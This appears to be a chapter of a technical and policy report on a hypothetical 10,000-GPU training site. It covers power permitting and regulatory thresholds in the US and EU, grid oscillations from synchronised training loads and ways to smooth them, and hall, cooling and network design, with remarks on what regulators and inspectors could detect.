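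The legality of the turbines depended on whether they were temporary. xAI said that they were and that it was complying with the law. The Shelby County Health Department, the local air regulator, considered turbines exempt from its permit requirement if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. The law center and the civil rights organisation NAACP argued that this exemption did not cover such large machines and that xAI was breaking the federal Clean Air Act. They also pointed out that the nearest neighbourhoods, which are mostly Black, already had poor air.

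In July 2025 the health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. xAI said it would fit pollution controls that would make the plant unusually clean for its type. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on turbine emissions and rejected the idea that portable turbines need no permit because they are "non-road engines". By then the turbines had already served their purpose, and Colossus had been training models for more than a year.

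Because xAI generated power on site, a county health department had more influence over one of the world's largest AI clusters than any AI regulator had at the time. The department could limit nitrogen oxide emissions and require records, but it had no authority to ask what xAI was training. The photographed turbines averaged about 12 megawatts each, so two would run the example site. A developer could have them delivered before any official had decided whether the turbines needed a permit.

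### Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires large-load customers, generally those of 75 megawatts or more, to give more information before they connect. New large-load customers must also be able to reduce their demand when the grid is close to failing.

The state's Public Utility Commission is still writing the detailed rules. In November 2026 its staff asked for comments on a standard connection contract, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Under the contract, customers would pay the full cost of their connection, disclose their energy and water use, and let ERCOT and commission staff audit what they report. The staff also asked whether the contract should forbid customers from assigning it to someone else. A ban would make it harder for a site to change hands quietly.

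On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid, and a pause until the audit was finished. Large customers had asked ERCOT, the grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits.

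The two pauses differed in scope. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reads the August order as covering data centres of any size in ERCOT's queue, but in practice ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres faced delay and that many other projects fell outside the order. The September order had no size limit. It covered "all permits related to data center projects", according to the governor's letter, quoted in Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*.

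A new 20-megawatt site would therefore probably have escaped the freeze on grid start-ups but still been held up by environmental permitting. The environmental agency issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater on building sites, and a new data centre with backup generators is likely to need both. A tenant moving into an existing hall might not have needed either.

The environmental pause ended in mid-November. National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the other pause. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss them a week later. Policy could change again in January, when Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, takes office. She has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

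### Federal rules on large loads

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, to consider common rules for connecting large loads. FERC's page on the proposal generally defines large loads as those of more than 20 megawatts. The H100 version of the example site, at 16.8 megawatts, would have fallen just below that threshold and the GB200 version just above it. Lowering each GPU's power limit to 1,020 watts would have brought the GB200 version below it too.

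The commission chose a higher threshold in its orders of 18 June 2026, which require the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. The orders apply to new commercial or industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Loads that share a site with a generator come under separate provisions. The example site's peak demand is below 50 megawatts, and if it connects to an ordinary distribution circuit, its voltage is also too low.

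These thresholds are provisional. Grid operators may propose other definitions that they can show are reasonable, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*. The operators filed their proposals on 16 November 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, proposed to study new loads and new power stations together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

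### Energy reporting in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on their energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy. The H100 version has 28 times that much IT power and the GB200 version about 37 times. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Sites above 1 megawatt are also expected to use their waste heat unless their operators can show that it isn't feasible.

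The reports go into a European database that is public only in aggregate. A regulator with access to the individual entries could use them to list buildings large enough for AI training, though the entries would not identify the models or the tenants who trained them. The American rules don't make such a list possible for data centres of this size.

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A run of 10^25 operations would use about 11.7 gigawatt-hours at the H100 version of the site and 6.1 at the GB200 version. An official could compare a developer's estimate with the site's annual report only after learning which site the developer had used.

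### Below the power thresholds and above the training thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | H100 version (17 MW) | GB200 version (22 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas large-load rules | 75 MW | Below | Below |
| US federal orders, June 2026 | 50 MW and above 69 kV | Below | Below |
| US federal proposal, October 2025 | More than 20 MW | Below | Above |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of IT power | Above | Above |
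| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Above after 29 days | Above after 12 days |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | Above after 289 days | Above after 116 days |

A site of this size can therefore train a model that is subject to the strictest duties in European AI law without counting as a large load in the United States. So can considerably larger sites. A site drawing just under 50 megawatts could run about 22,700 GB200 GPUs, which would reach 10^26 operations in 51 days. A site drawing just under 75 megawatts could run about 34,000, which would take 34 days.

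The mismatch arises because energy regulators are concerned with overloaded lines and who pays for new ones. A cryptocurrency mine drawing 80 megawatts strains the Texas grid more than the example site does, even though it will never train a language model. Anyone using large-load filings to find AI training sites will therefore miss those the size of the example site and find many sites that have nothing to do with AI.

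### Power approval as a means of governing AI

Sastry and colleagues listed permits and power connections among the things that make large clusters easy to detect. Using the approval itself as a control also has some appeal, because approval comes early, often before the chips arrive, and a site can't run without it.

Few of the bodies that approve a data centre could lawfully refuse a site because a tenant might train a dangerous model there. A utility can turn a customer away, or make it wait, because the lines are full, the equipment is unsafe or the customer won't pay for the upgrade. A planning authority can object to noise, traffic, water use or the height of a building. An air regulator can refuse a permit for generators that pollute too much. If one of these bodies refused a site because of what a tenant might train, the developer would object that other customers with the same load,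 such as a film studio, had been connected.

Energy regulators also face legal constraints. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads. Under the plan, large loads without matching new generation would have been cut off when power was short. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that this part intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. If a rule about electricity shortages can fail on those grounds, a grid operator's rule about AI risk would have little chance without a new law. States have more room to act, because FERC left retail terms and the siting and permitting of power stations to them, according to its summary of the June orders.

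In Texas, a letter from the governor stopped grid approvals on the day he sent it. He listed public funding, power, water, effects on neighbours and ownership as subjects for the audit, but not what the computers would be used for. The pause was incomplete. In October, two campaign groups noticed that the environmental agency was still clearing some data-centre construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency suspended those permits, then shut down its electronic filing system so that staff could check paper applications by hand. Developers could also legally avoid the grid pause, for example by building in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or generating all their own power.

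Our leased hall may not need any new approval. The colocation operator obtained its 20 megawatts years ago, perhaps for a bank's servers, and no utility has to consent when a new tenant installs GPUs. Refusing new grid connections would not affect this site, and it might push developers towards buildings like it, where they are harder to spot.

A duty to notify seems more promising than a power to refuse. Utilities could tell an AI regulator about any computing site above a certain size, including existing sites whose load rises sharply, and the regulator could then ask the owner about chips and tenants. To catch every site able to reach 10^26 operations in a year, the threshold would have to be about 13 megawatts for H100s and 7 for GB200s, and lower still for the next generation of chips. Plenty of ordinary data centres draw 7 megawatts, so most notices would be about them. The regulator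 would also have to keep the answers confidential. In the Texas audit, 95 per cent of more than 400 projects answered the state's questions, but by 3 December only six were willing to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought many were reluctant to publish their exact locations, and offered to name only the county.

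## Keeping synchronised GPU load from disturbing the grid

A utility that has agreed to supply 17 or 22 megawatts still has to cope with sudden changes in the site's demand. An ordinary data centre serves many unrelated users, whose requests come at different times, so its power demand largely evens out. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) calls this load diversity and notes that grids have relied on it for over a century. A training run has very little of it, because all 10,000 GPUs work on one job and their power rises and falls together.

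### Why training makes power swing

A large training run repeats a cycle, called an iteration, roughly every one to ten seconds. Each GPU first processes its own share of the data at close to full power. The GPUs then exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and no GPU can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete. Software can do part of the exchange while the GPUs are still calculating, but during the rest they mostly wait, and their power draw drops until the next iteration begins.

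An H100's power draw can drop by about 80 per cent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). If all 10,000 GPUs in the H100 version of the example site drop from 700 watts to 140 at once, the site's load falls by 5.6 megawatts, a third of its 16.8-megawatt total. In the GB200 version, the same percentage drop in GPU power would cut the load by 9.6 megawatts out of 22.

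The size of the swing varies widely between jobs. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, assume that each H100 falls to its idle power of about 100 watts. Including losses between the grid and the chip, they calculate a swing of 6.7 megawatts for 10,000 GPUs. They regard this as an upper bound, because GPUs that are exchanging data are not fully idle. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average drop of 30 per cent, which would be about 2 megawatts for 10,000 GPUs.

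Power also changes sharply when a job starts, saves a checkpoint, crashes or ends. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the Stanford group behind EasyRider, describes a fault in a training job on a 40-megawatt H100 cluster. Demand fell at up to 193.7 megawatts per second. A good 200-megawatt gas turbine can change its output by perhaps 0.5 megawatts per second, so it would need about 11 seconds to follow even the 5.6-megawatt drop.

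On a large grid, many generators share the adjustment, and 5.6 megawatts is a small amount. A site that runs on its own generators must make the whole adjustment with them. If four 5.5-megawatt generators supply the GB200 version, a 9.6-megawatt drop equals the output of nearly two of them. Such a site would need to smooth its load regardless of the utility's rules.

### Why the rhythm matters

Generators on a grid turn in step because the transmission lines between them pull back any that run ahead. After a disturbance, the generators in one region may run slightly ahead of those in another, then slightly behind, for several cycles before they settle. Each grid has natural frequencies at which these swings occur. Chaudhary and colleagues put swings between whole regions at 0.1 to 0.7 hertz, or one cycle every 1.4 to 10 seconds. Training iterations often take about as long as one of these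 cycles.

If a load rises and falls at one of these frequencies, each cycle adds to the swing until the grid's damping removes as much energy per cycle as the load puts in. Engineers call this a forced oscillation. In 2019 a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200-megawatt oscillation at 0.25 hertz, which lasted 18 minutes and still measured 50 megawatts in New England.

To estimate the effect of a training job, Chaudhary and colleagues treat its power as a square wave and take the strongest smooth wave within it:

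wave amplitude = (2 ÷ π) × full swing × sin(π × share of time spent computing)

For a 6.7-megawatt swing, the amplitude is about 2.5 megawatts if the GPUs compute for 80 per cent of each iteration, and 4.2 megawatts if they compute for half of it. At the natural frequency, the power surging back and forth between two regions is then

surge between regions = wave amplitude × share factor ÷ (2 × damping ratio)

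The share factor depends on how heavy the generators in the two regions are, and is 0.64 in the test grid. With light damping (a ratio of 0.03), the 2.5 megawatts grow to about 27. At the same damping, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cause a 266-megawatt oscillation, larger than the one the Florida turbine caused.

Changing the iteration length can avoid most of this disturbance. For the 100,000-GPU cluster, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated that lengthening each iteration from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds would make the disturbance 7.4 times smaller.

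Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, found a similar sensitivity in a small, weak grid with poor damping. The grid became unstable when a data centre's load swung at the grid's natural frequency by about 41 megawatts each way. It withstood swings of 75 megawatts each way when they were 10 per cent slower, and 136 megawatts each way when they were 10 per cent faster.

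### What the simulations say about a 20-megawatt site

Most simulations have used much larger loads than the example site.

| Study | Grid model | AI load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | New England, 39 nodes, 6.1 GW | 100,000 H100s, 78 MW at peak | Frequency moved by 75 millihertz at resonance with light damping; their limit was 50 |
| Krajacic and colleagues | Four nodes, weak outside connection | One site averaging 150 MW | Unstable when the load swung 80 MW each way |
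| Krajacic and colleagues | Five areas, 14 generators | Two sites, each swinging 5 MW each way | Oscillation about doubled when both swung in step |
| Ko and Zhu | Western North America, 179 nodes, 60.8 GW | Seven sites of 1 GW | Frequency swings of up to about 0.2 hertz from peak to trough |
| Ko and Zhu | Part of the eastern grid, 140 nodes, 27.7 GW | Three sites of 1 GW | Swings of up to about 0.1 hertz |

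The test with two sites comes closest. Each site drew roughly 25 to 34 megawatts, judging by the percentages Krajacic and colleagues give. Each site's load swung by 10 megawatts from peak to trough, compared with 5.6 to 6.7 megawatts for the H100 version of the example site, and the grid remained stable. At the three most sensitive locations, a single site would have had to swing by 62 to 217 megawatts each way before the oscillation grew without limit. The H100 version swings by about 3 megawatts each way.

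Chaudhary and colleagues calculate a maximum safe number of GPUs. At the worst iteration length and with light damping, the limit is 66,900 H100s if the GPUs compute for 80 per cent of the time and 39,300 if they compute for half of it. Both are well above 10,000. They say that lower natural frequencies, like those measured in the real Eastern Interconnection, would cut the limits to about a third, which would bring the lower one to roughly 13,000. But that comparison keeps the inertia of the small test grid, and the real interconnection has far more.

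The results for gigawatt sites are harder to apply because Ko and Zhu's western model had unstable natural frequencies before they added any AI load. The sizes of the oscillations it produced are therefore more useful for comparing cases than as forecasts. In one comparison, Ko and Zhu replaced seven conventional generators with renewable ones. This reduced the grid's inertia, but the oscillations became smaller because the change also removed a natural frequency close to the frequency at which the training jobs' load varied.

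A single 10,000-GPU site on a strong grid is therefore unlikely to make distant generators oscillate. But these models cover transmission grids, and the example site would probably connect to a distribution circuit, where a 6-megawatt swing could make the neighbours' lights flicker. The utility would have to study that case separately.

Several small sites could together disturb the grid as much as one large site. In the test with two sites, the oscillation roughly doubled when their loads rose and fell together, and fell to about 3 per cent of the single-site level when they were half a cycle apart. Unrelated jobs at different sites will drift in and out of step, but a developer who split one training run across nearby sites and exchanged results at every iteration would keep their loads in step all the time.

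### When many data centres disconnect at once

Data centres can also disturb a grid when they suddenly stop drawing power from it. A short circuit on a transmission line makes the voltage dip over a wide area, often for a fraction of a second. A data centre's uninterruptible power supply may respond by switching the servers to batteries, which keeps them running but removes their load from the grid.

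In July 2024 a single transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load to drop off the grid within seconds. Bashir and colleagues report that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, compared this to the sudden loss of a large nuclear plant. Unlike a plant failure, though, the loss of load left the grid with too much generation. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT has found that losing 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of data-centre load at once could destabilise the whole grid, according to Jensen and colleagues.

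The Virginia event began with a fault on the grid, so Bashir and colleagues seem wrong to present it as an example of the rapid swings that AI training causes. The backup system would have disconnected the servers even if they were only handling web pages, and smoothing a training job would not have helped. The operator has to set that system to tolerate brief voltage dips and to return the load gradually afterwards. In a leased hall, the colocation operator usually controls those settings.

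Small sites matter more for voltage dips than for oscillations, because a dip reaches all the sites in an area at almost the same moment, and those with similar equipment will respond in the same way. About 90 sites like the H100 version would add up to the load that Virginia lost.

NERC has since issued two alerts. The first, in September 2025, recommended how the industry should study, connect, commission and operate large loads. The second, in May 2026, was a stronger Level 3 alert listing "essential actions" for computing loads. Chaudhary and colleagues report that it directs grid planners to identify vulnerable areas and grid operators to issue dispatch instructions to large computing loads. Alerts are not enforceable standards, but the utilities and grid operators that receive them must report back to NERC. Because the alerts are not addressed to data-centre owners, an owner is most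 likely to encounter the new demands as terms in a connection contract.

### Filler computation

The cheapest way to smooth a training job's power draw is to have the GPUs run unneeded computations while they wait. Meta did this on the GB200 cluster whose power planning Ardestani and colleagues described. Its engineers first considered starting the extra work only when power dropped, but that would have required large changes to PyTorch, the training framework, and Meta's power readings arrived too slowly to trigger the work in time.

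Ardestani and colleagues chose a small program that runs on every GPU throughout the job. It repeats arithmetic on numbers already inside the processor, so it doesn't compete with the training job for memory, and it can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. The program also times its own instructions. If they slow down, the training job probably needs the same circuits, so the program stops using them. They report that this completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's power trace and slowed applications by less than 3 per cent. A developer can turn the program on with one software setting.

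Suppose each H100 in the example site computes for 80 per cent of the time at 700 watts and waits for the rest at 140. Keeping the GPUs at 700 watts while they wait would add an average of 1.1 megawatts to the site's load. Over a year of continuous training, the extra electricity would cost about $980,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling.

The lost speed could cost more. A 3 per cent slowdown equals losing 300 of the 10,000 GPUs, worth about $5.3 million a year at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Meta's figure is an upper limit, so a developer should measure the slowdown on its own job before choosing this method.

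### Power limits in firmware

GPU firmware can limit how fast power rises when a job starts and keep the chip drawing power for a while after the job stops. Jensen and colleagues describe a version in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, the successors to the GB200. Capacitors in the rack's power supplies cover changes of up to about 60 milliseconds, and the firmware handles longer ones by capping power use or deliberately wasting power. Jensen and colleagues say this system wastes energy and makes operators dependent on one manufacturer's product, but they did not test it, and they have a reason to stress its faults because they developed a competing system.

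An ordinary power cap helps only a little, because capping a GB200 GPU at 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 reduces its power swing by at most 200 watts.

### Storage in the rack

EasyRider puts a battery and an electrical filter between each rack and the rest of the building. The filter, made of capacitors and inductors, absorbs changes in power demand that last less than about 50 milliseconds. For longer changes, the battery charges when the rack's demand falls and discharges when it rises. Analogue circuits control this directly, so smoothing does not depend on software detecting the change. Software only keeps the battery near half charge.

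The designers choose how quickly the grid has to take over from the battery. In the prototype,

change in grid power per second = 0.1 × power the battery is still covering

After a 5.6-megawatt drop, the site's demand on the grid would start to fall by 0.56 megawatts per second, close to what a single large gas turbine can follow. It would complete 95 per cent of the change in 30 seconds. The batteries would have to absorb only about 16 kilowatt-hours, but at 5.6 megawatts. The same rule reduces a swing that repeats at 0.6 hertz about 38-fold.

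Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype and ran it on a recorded power trace from a large training job. It kept changes in grid power below 10 per cent of the rated power per second, and kept fast fluctuations within the limit they had set. On an old server with two GPUs, it used 19 per cent less energy than filler computation. That result may not apply to a modern cluster, partly because their filler program needed a 41-second warm-up. A battery-ageing model predicted that the battery would last about ten years under heavy power swings and 60 under lighter ones.

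Parts for the prototype cost $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, equipping the 12.8 megawatts of servers in the H100 version would cost about $4.5 million. The equipment would take more than four years to pay for itself if it saved only the electricity used for filler computation, but less than one year if filler does slow training by 3 per cent. Labour and certification would add to the cost, while mass production might lower it. The design is for racks that run on 400 or 800 volts of direct current, so the H100 servers, which have their own power supplies, would need extra conversion equipment.

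### Site batteries and the choice between methods

A battery at the grid connection smooths the whole site's power demand and requires no changes to the racks or the training software. Jensen and colleagues object that the owner must buy enough battery capacity for the full expected load at the start, that a single failure exposes the grid to every rack's power swings, and that the site's internal wiring still carries those swings. Buying the full capacity early matters less at the example site, where all the GPUs arrive together.

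| Method | Evidence of smoothing | Main cost | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different iteration length | 7.4-fold reduction in a calculation | Possibly slower training | Developer |
| Filler computation | Pulses removed on Meta's cluster | Electricity and up to 3% of speed | Developer |
| GPU firmware | Described by a competitor, not tested | Electricity, some speed | Chip maker and server owner |
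| Rack storage | Limits met on a 10 kW prototype | About 35 cents per watt in parts | Server owner |
| Site battery | Described by a competitor, not tested | Battery, conversion losses | Building owner or colocation operator |

The smoothing does not have to be perfect. Ko and Zhu reduced the load fluctuations by 50 to 90 per cent and found that the benefit levelled off beyond a certain point. Reducing the fluctuations at the data centre also worked much better than adding damping to generators across the grid.

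In our leased hall, the colocation operator probably holds the connection contract, so the utility will complain to the operator about swings in power demand that the tenant's code causes. The tenant can smooth these swings cheaply but can also turn the smoothing off, perhaps to run a few per cent faster. If the contract with the utility limits how fast demand may change, the operator would be safer with a site battery, or with rack storage that the cloud provider must keep in service.

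### Monitoring what tenants do to the power supply

Researchers have shown that a tenant could also deliberately use its workload to disturb a data centre's power supply. An operator therefore can't rely only on smoothing software that the tenant runs, and must measure each tenant's power draw itself.

Ordinary meters may be too slow to show rapid swings in GPU load. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records a value every few seconds. A swing that repeats every second would almost disappear from this record. A faster meter on the supply to each hall or row would show it, and the operator could compare the times of the swings with the cloud provider's record of which jobs were running.

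The lease should limit how quickly a tenant's power draw may change and specify what the operator and the cloud provider may do if the tenant exceeds that limit. Outside an emergency, the cloud provider should lower the GPUs' power limits in steps, because stopping the whole job at once would cause another large drop in power. Few people should have access to the detailed power readings, which can reveal something about the tenant's computation.

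## Laying out the halls, cooling and network

Builders settle the site and floor first, then rack density and cooling, then cable routes, and finally the network, because the earlier choices are harder to change later. An operator can replace network switches over a few weekends but can't strengthen a floor while 1.5-tonne racks are running on it.

### Site and floor

ASHRAE puts a GB200-class rack at about 3,300 pounds, or 1.5 tonnes, so the 139 racks in the GB200 version of the example site weigh about 208 tonnes. The server maker Supermicro lists the rack's footprint as 600 by 1,068 millimetres, so the load directly beneath it is about 2.3 tonnes per square metre. Assuming 3 square metres per rack, including aisles, the average load is 0.5 tonnes per square metre, about twice what engineers usually allow for in an office. The corridor from the loading bay, and any lift, must also be able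 to carry a full rack.

Older data halls often have a raised floor, a platform of removable panels with space underneath for cold air and cables. AMD considers raised floors increasingly impractical for racks above 6,500 pounds. A GB200 rack weighs about half that, so weight alone doesn't rule out a reinforced raised floor. Large coolant pipes are a bigger problem because they are awkward to route under the panels and prone to leaks. ASHRAE reports that most 50-megawatt AI sites use reinforced concrete slabs instead.

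An H100 rack with four servers of about 130 kilograms each weighs well under a tonne. A hall that once held a bank's servers could probably hold H100 racks without modification, but it would need a structural survey before GB200 racks were installed.

The plot also needs outdoor space for cooling equipment. Dry coolers need more space than cooling towers of the same capacity, and a site surrounded by other buildings may not have room for them.

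### Rack density

Each H100 server gives off up to 10.2 kilowatts of heat, so the number of servers a rack can hold depends on how much heat air can remove. Cruzes puts the limit at 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, ASHRAE at about 40 and AMD at 45. The site needs 625 racks with two servers in each (20 kilowatts) but only 313 with four (41 kilowatts), so the choice of limit can double the size of the hall. AMD says rear-door heat exchangers, which are water-filled radiators that cool the air as it leaves the rack, can raise the limit to between 50 and 80 kilowatts in some cases.

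A GB200 buyer has much less choice, because NVIDIA packs 72 GPUs into one rack so that short copper cables can link them. The server maker HPE rates the rack at 132 kilowatts, which is about three times AMD's limit for air cooling and a tenth more than the 120 kilowatts per rack in the site's power budget. A tenant who wants to run every GPU at full power needs electricity and cooling for 132 kilowatts per rack.

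The 139 GPU racks cover only 89 square metres, but they also need supporting racks. A configuration in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* has 10 management racks for every 16 GPU racks. At that ratio, the example site would need 87 management racks, and the hall would cover about 680 square metres including aisles. The H100 version needs 940 to 1,900 square metres, not counting supporting racks. The denser GB200 racks are harder to cool, but the hall to guard is smaller.

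### Liquid and air cooling

Of the 132 kilowatts in HPE's rating, 115 go into the coolant and 17 into the air. The coolant flow follows from

litres per second = kilowatts of heat ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise in °C)

Removing 115 kilowatts of heat from a rack takes 2.7 litres of coolant a second, or 164 a minute, if the coolant warms by 10°C on its way through. Alliance Chemical, a supplier writing for data-centre engineers, gives a similar range of 170 to 195 litres a minute. Letting the coolant warm by 20°C halves the required flow.

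| | One GB200 rack | 139 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.5 tonnes | 208 tonnes |
| Heat into liquid | 115 kW | 16.0 MW |
| Heat into air | 17 kW | 2.4 MW |
| Coolant per minute, 10°C rise | 164 litres | 22,800 litres |
| Coolant per minute, 20°C rise | 82 litres | 11,400 litres |

The flow determines the size of the pipes, which are hard to replace later. Lenovo rates the next model, the GB300 rack, at 135 kilowatts with peaks up to 155, and about 90 per cent of its heat goes into liquid. An owner who may install such racks in the same hall should size the pipes for roughly a fifth more peak heat.

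GIGABYTE lists a large coolant distribution unit that handles 1,350 kilowatts. Twelve of these could serve the whole site, with at least one more as a spare. It also lists a 200-kilowatt unit that fits inside a rack. A failure would affect only 72 GPUs, but the site would need 139 units. Supermicro (2025) sells liquid-to-air units for buildings with no water loop. These release the heat into the hall, where the building's air conditioning has to remove it, so they would suit a few racks in a leased hall far better than a site with 139 racks.

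Leaks are a new risk for operators used to air cooling. ASHRAE recommends drains, moisture-sensing cables under every rack, and automatic valves that shut off one zone at a time. The size of a zone determines how many GPUs lose cooling after a leak, a false alarm or an attack on the cooling controls.

### Water use and electricity

A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* puts water use at roughly 2.6 million US gallons, or 9,800 cubic metres, per megawatt per year. That is plausible, since removing a megawatt of heat for a year by evaporation alone would take about 13,000 cubic metres. At NVIDIA's rate, cooling the 18.3-megawatt IT load of the GB200 version would take about 180,000 cubic metres a year, and cooling the 14-megawatt load of the H100 version about 138,000.

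Operators have traditionally accepted the water use because evaporation saves electricity. Without evaporation, a site must run refrigeration whenever the outside air is too warm to cool the water. The GB200 version avoids much of this trade-off because its racks can run on warm water from dry coolers.

ASHRAE compares a conventional chilled-water plant at a PUE of 1.40 with dry coolers at 1.10. For the GB200 version, that difference saves 5.5 megawatts, or about $4.8 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The saving depends on what the dry coolers replace. Against air-cooled equipment, ASHRAE gives a lower figure for a 50-megawatt site, equivalent to about $1.5 million at this scale. Dry coolers cost three to four times as much to install as cooling towers, although the owner saves the cost of a refrigeration plant.

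NVIDIA acknowledges that waterless systems may struggle in warm places unless the computers tolerate higher temperatures. On the hottest afternoons, an operator can spray a little water into the coolers or use more electricity to run refrigeration. A site with neither a water permit nor spare electricity has to slow its GPUs, so, as Cruzes points out, a water permit can limit computation.

### Cable routes

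In halls built on a concrete slab, builders usually run power, cooling pipes and network cables overhead. AMD notes that this adds visual clutter, but an inspector can follow a cable without lifting floor panels. In NVIDIA's design, the network ports are at the front of the rack, facing the cold aisle, so nobody has to enter the hot aisle to trace a connection.

The trays have to hold a lot of cable. Each of the 10,008 GPUs needs a link to the network between racks, and a non-blocking network, in which GPUs never wait for a free path, needs that many links at every tier of switches. With three tiers, the site would have about 30,000 links. A builder who plans to add tenants, or to keep one tenant's cables apart from another's, should leave room for separate trays from the start.

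### The networks inside and between racks

The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack share a scale-up network. NVIDIA's *Hardware* describes nine switch trays, each with two switch chips, connected to the GPUs through a copper backplane. Every GPU is linked to all 18 chips, so it can reach any other GPU in the rack through a single switch chip. Each GPU has a total bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes a second, or 0.9 in each direction, according to NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for GB200 clusters.

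The scale-out network connects GPUs in different racks. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit link, which carries 0.05 terabytes a second in each direction, one-eighteenth of its speed within the rack. Developers therefore try to divide a training job so that the GPUs that exchange data most often are in the same rack. In the H100 version, the scale-up network covers only the eight GPUs in one server, so more traffic has to use the slower links.

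Scale-out switches form a tree. Leaf switches connect to the GPUs, spine switches connect the leaves within a group of racks, and core switches connect the groups. For 9,216 GPUs in 128 racks, NVIDIA specifies 512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core switches. In that design, 64 links fill every port on each core switch, so the other 11 of the example site's 139 racks would need a different core arrangement or would have to share some capacity. Scaling up in proportion gives about 1,130 switches for all 139 racks.

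### What an inspector could see at the boundary

NVIDIA recommends at least two 100-gigabit links to the outside for a unit of eight racks. The unit's 576 GPUs have a combined scale-out capacity of 230,400 gigabits a second, which is 1,152 times the capacity of two such links. The scale-up network has 18 times the scale-out capacity. These figures are capacities, not measured traffic. An owner could buy a faster outside connection, but even ten times the recommended minimum would be less than 1 per cent of the scale-out capacity.

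An inspector who recorded all network traffic entering and leaving the data centre would see data arriving, users logging in and results being sent out, much of it encrypted. A training run could continue for a month with almost none of its GPU-to-GPU traffic going outside. The exception is a run split across several sites, which has to exchange results over outside links and might show up as large transfers at regular intervals.

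To learn more, the inspector would need records from inside. NVIDIA's management software collects measurements from the scale-out switches and, separately, from the switches in each rack. The measurements show which machines exchange data and how much, without necessarily revealing its content. The inspector has to rely on whoever runs the software, though. In our leased hall that is probably the cloud provider, since the colocation operator has no reason to have an account.

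### Four zones in one building

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones by function and leave the builder to choose the rooms. One sensible arrangement for the example site is as follows.

| Zone | What happens there | Place in the example building |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Data preparation, training and inference | The main hall, with the GPU racks and their switches |
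| Data storage | Storage of training data, checkpoints and finished models | A locked room beside the hall |
| Access | Logins, data transfers and requests to models | A small room where the outside fibre enters |
| Management | Job scheduling, configuration, monitoring and logs | A locked control room, with a connection to every server |

The access zone is the natural place to limit how fast data can leave. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits for high-security sites. These limits work best if all traffic uses one exit, because a tenant's private fibre running straight into the computing hall would bypass them.

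The management zone is harder to confine to a room. Each server's baseboard management controller belongs to it but sits in the computing hall, where anyone working on the rack can reach it. NVIDIA's design runs the controllers' network on the same Ethernet switches as the storage and user networks, and separates them in software. The same document lists the controllers among devices that should be physically isolated from users. Full physical isolation requires separate switches and cables, which are much cheaper to install before the racks are full.

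NVIDIA also expects the customer to connect the cluster to the building management system, which supervises power and cooling. The connection helps the cluster respond to leaks and overheating, but it could give an intruder a path between the computers and the power and cooling equipment.

### Failures and checkpoints

In an ordinary synchronised training job, one failed GPU stops all the others. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every five hours, even though a job on a single GPU would be interrupted only about once every six years.

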